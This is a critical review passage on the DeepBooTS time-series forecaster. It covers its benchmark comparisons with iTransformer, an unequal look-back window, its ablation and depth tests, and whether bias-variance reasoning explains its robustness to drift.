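The experiments compare DeepBooTS with 18 other methods. The main test covers six groups of data on electricity, traffic, weather and solar power. Most forecasts extend 96 to 720 time steps ahead, but those for PEMS, a second set of Californian traffic data, extend 12 to 48. The average improvement of 15.8 per cent matches the reduction in mean squared error relative to iTransformer, a transformer that treats each variable's window as one unit. However, DeepBooTS had a look-back window of 336 steps in that comparison, while iTransformer had only 96.

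| Dataset | iTransformer, 96 steps | DeepBooTS, 96 steps | DeepBooTS, 336 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity transformers | 0.383 | 0.362 | 0.346 |
| Traffic | 0.428 | 0.406 | 0.373 |
| Electricity use | 0.178 | 0.166 | 0.158 |
| Weather | 0.258 | 0.245 | 0.227 |
| Solar power | 0.233 | 0.227 | 0.197 |
| PEMS | 0.113 | 0.109 | 0.075 |
| Average reduction in error | – | 4.8% | 15.8% |

With equal windows, the improvement is still a useful 4.8 per cent, and DeepBooTS beats iTransformer on all six datasets. But TimeMixer, another recent forecaster, has lower errors than the 96-step version on weather (0.240) and solar power (0.216).

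All six errors for the 336-step version also appear in the Minusformer paper. That paper reports an 11.9 per cent improvement over iTransformer, using a score that also counts absolute error, and a 3.0 per cent improvement when both models use windows of 96 steps.

DeepBooTS also reduced squared error by 8.9 and 6.2 per cent compared with the previous best method on two large collections of mobile-network traffic. When forecasting one variable from its own past, it had errors on average 4.8 per cent lower than those of Periodformer, an earlier transformer from a paper with the same first author. But it did worse than Periodformer on exchange rates, with an error of 1.02 against Periodformer's 0.75 when forecasting 720 days ahead. Exchange rates have no fixed level to return to, so one might expect a drift-resistant method to do especially well on them.

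These results show that DeepBooTS forecasts accurately, but not that it resists drift. Each score averages the errors over the whole test period, so a model could improve its score by forecasting better in ordinary weeks, even if it did no better after a change. Phungtua-eng and Yamamoto (2026) criticise this kind of evaluation more generally in *Are We Winning the Wrong Game?*, arguing that the field's concentration on a few datasets, fixed horizons and average errors defines success narrowly.

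There appears to be no published replication or detailed critique of DeepBooTS as of December 2026.

### Tests of the mechanism

Liang and colleagues also tested parts of the network separately. On the weather data, subtracting layer outputs from the input stream instead of adding them lowered the error from 0.262 to 0.256. The version with gates reached 0.249. These differences are modest, and repeated runs would show whether they exceed chance. The sign of a layer's output shouldn't matter much in the input stream, since attention and feedforward layers normally end in a linear step. The gates make the network about a third larger, so part of their benefit may come from the extra parameters.

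Another experiment compared the variance of several models' predictions by varying each model's settings, injecting noise and measuring how much its forecasts changed. DeepBooTS had the smallest variance and followed the true values most closely. But this measure combines sensitivity to settings with sensitivity to noise, while the bias-variance decomposition requires the variance between training samples and runs with the settings held fixed. Training each model on random halves of the data, divided by whole weeks, would measure that variance more directly.

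The depth test showed serious overfitting when iTransformer grew from 4 to 8 blocks, while DeepBooTS still performed well with 16. This is good evidence that DeepBooTS is easier to make deep. It is weaker evidence for the theorem, which suggests that variance should shrink in inverse proportion to the number of blocks. Going from 2 to 6 blocks should then remove two-thirds of the variance. In the paper's tests of individual settings, the error hardly changed:

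| Dataset | 2 blocks | 3 blocks | 4 blocks | 5 blocks | 6 blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity use | 0.137 | 0.137 | 0.137 | 0.138 | 0.137 |
| Traffic | 0.400 | 0.401 | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.401 |
| Weather | 0.160 | 0.156 | 0.160 | 0.159 | 0.157 |

Either variance was already a very small part of the error, or the extra blocks don't reduce it as the theorem suggests. Plots of the blocks' outputs support the second explanation. In a network with five blocks, the first two produced the strongest repeating patterns, the next two produced faster fluctuations, and the last produced a nearly constant baseline. Blocks that learn different parts of a forecast don't estimate the same quantity, so combining them doesn't average out their errors.

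A more direct test of the argument would be to train several copies of iTransformer separately and average their forecasts. The theorem about averaging applies to that ensemble. If the ensemble recovered most of DeepBooTS's advantage on later data, mainly by reducing variation between runs, the variance explanation would be much more convincing.

### Drift as a change of scale

Liang and colleagues' best reply is that much of the drift in these datasets is a change of scale. Fu and Yang describe changes in mean and variance as the main difficulty in time-series forecasting, and electricity use and road traffic often grow over time. If fluctuations double in size but keep the same pattern, RevIN's rescaling quadruples the variance between training runs. In that case, drift does raise variance, and an ensemble removes more error in absolute terms than it did before the drift.

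But the same rescaling also quadruples the squared bias. The earlier ensemble of ten models has a squared bias of 0.05, a variance of 0.20 for each model and a correlation of 0.3. Averaging reduces the error beyond noise from 0.25 to 0.124 before the drift, and from 1.00 to 0.496 after the scale doubles. The drift therefore adds 0.75 to a single model's error and 0.372 to the ensemble's, so averaging cuts the increase by about half. However, variance accounts for four-fifths of the single model's increase only because it accounted for four-fifths of that model's error before the drift. If bias had been the larger term, it would have accounted for most of the increase.

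The reply also works only if the relation between past and future stays the same after rescaling. This fails for the two cables, because safety equipment limits the load to 210 however large the earlier fluctuations were. A forecaster may therefore face a change of scale and a changed relation together. *Tackling Time-Series Forecasting Generalization via Mitigating Concept Drift* (Zhao et al., 2026) treats temporal shift and concept drift as separate problems and recommends dealing with temporal shift first. A change of scale would presumably count as temporal shift, and the changed relation would remain as a second problem.

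To check how much of the drift is a change of scale, one can freeze a trained forecaster, divide its squared error on each later window by the variance of the values in that window, and plot the average ratio by date. If only the scale has changed, the ratio should stay roughly level even as the raw error grows. If the ratio rises, something else has changed, such as the shape of the windows, the amount of noise or the relation between past and future.
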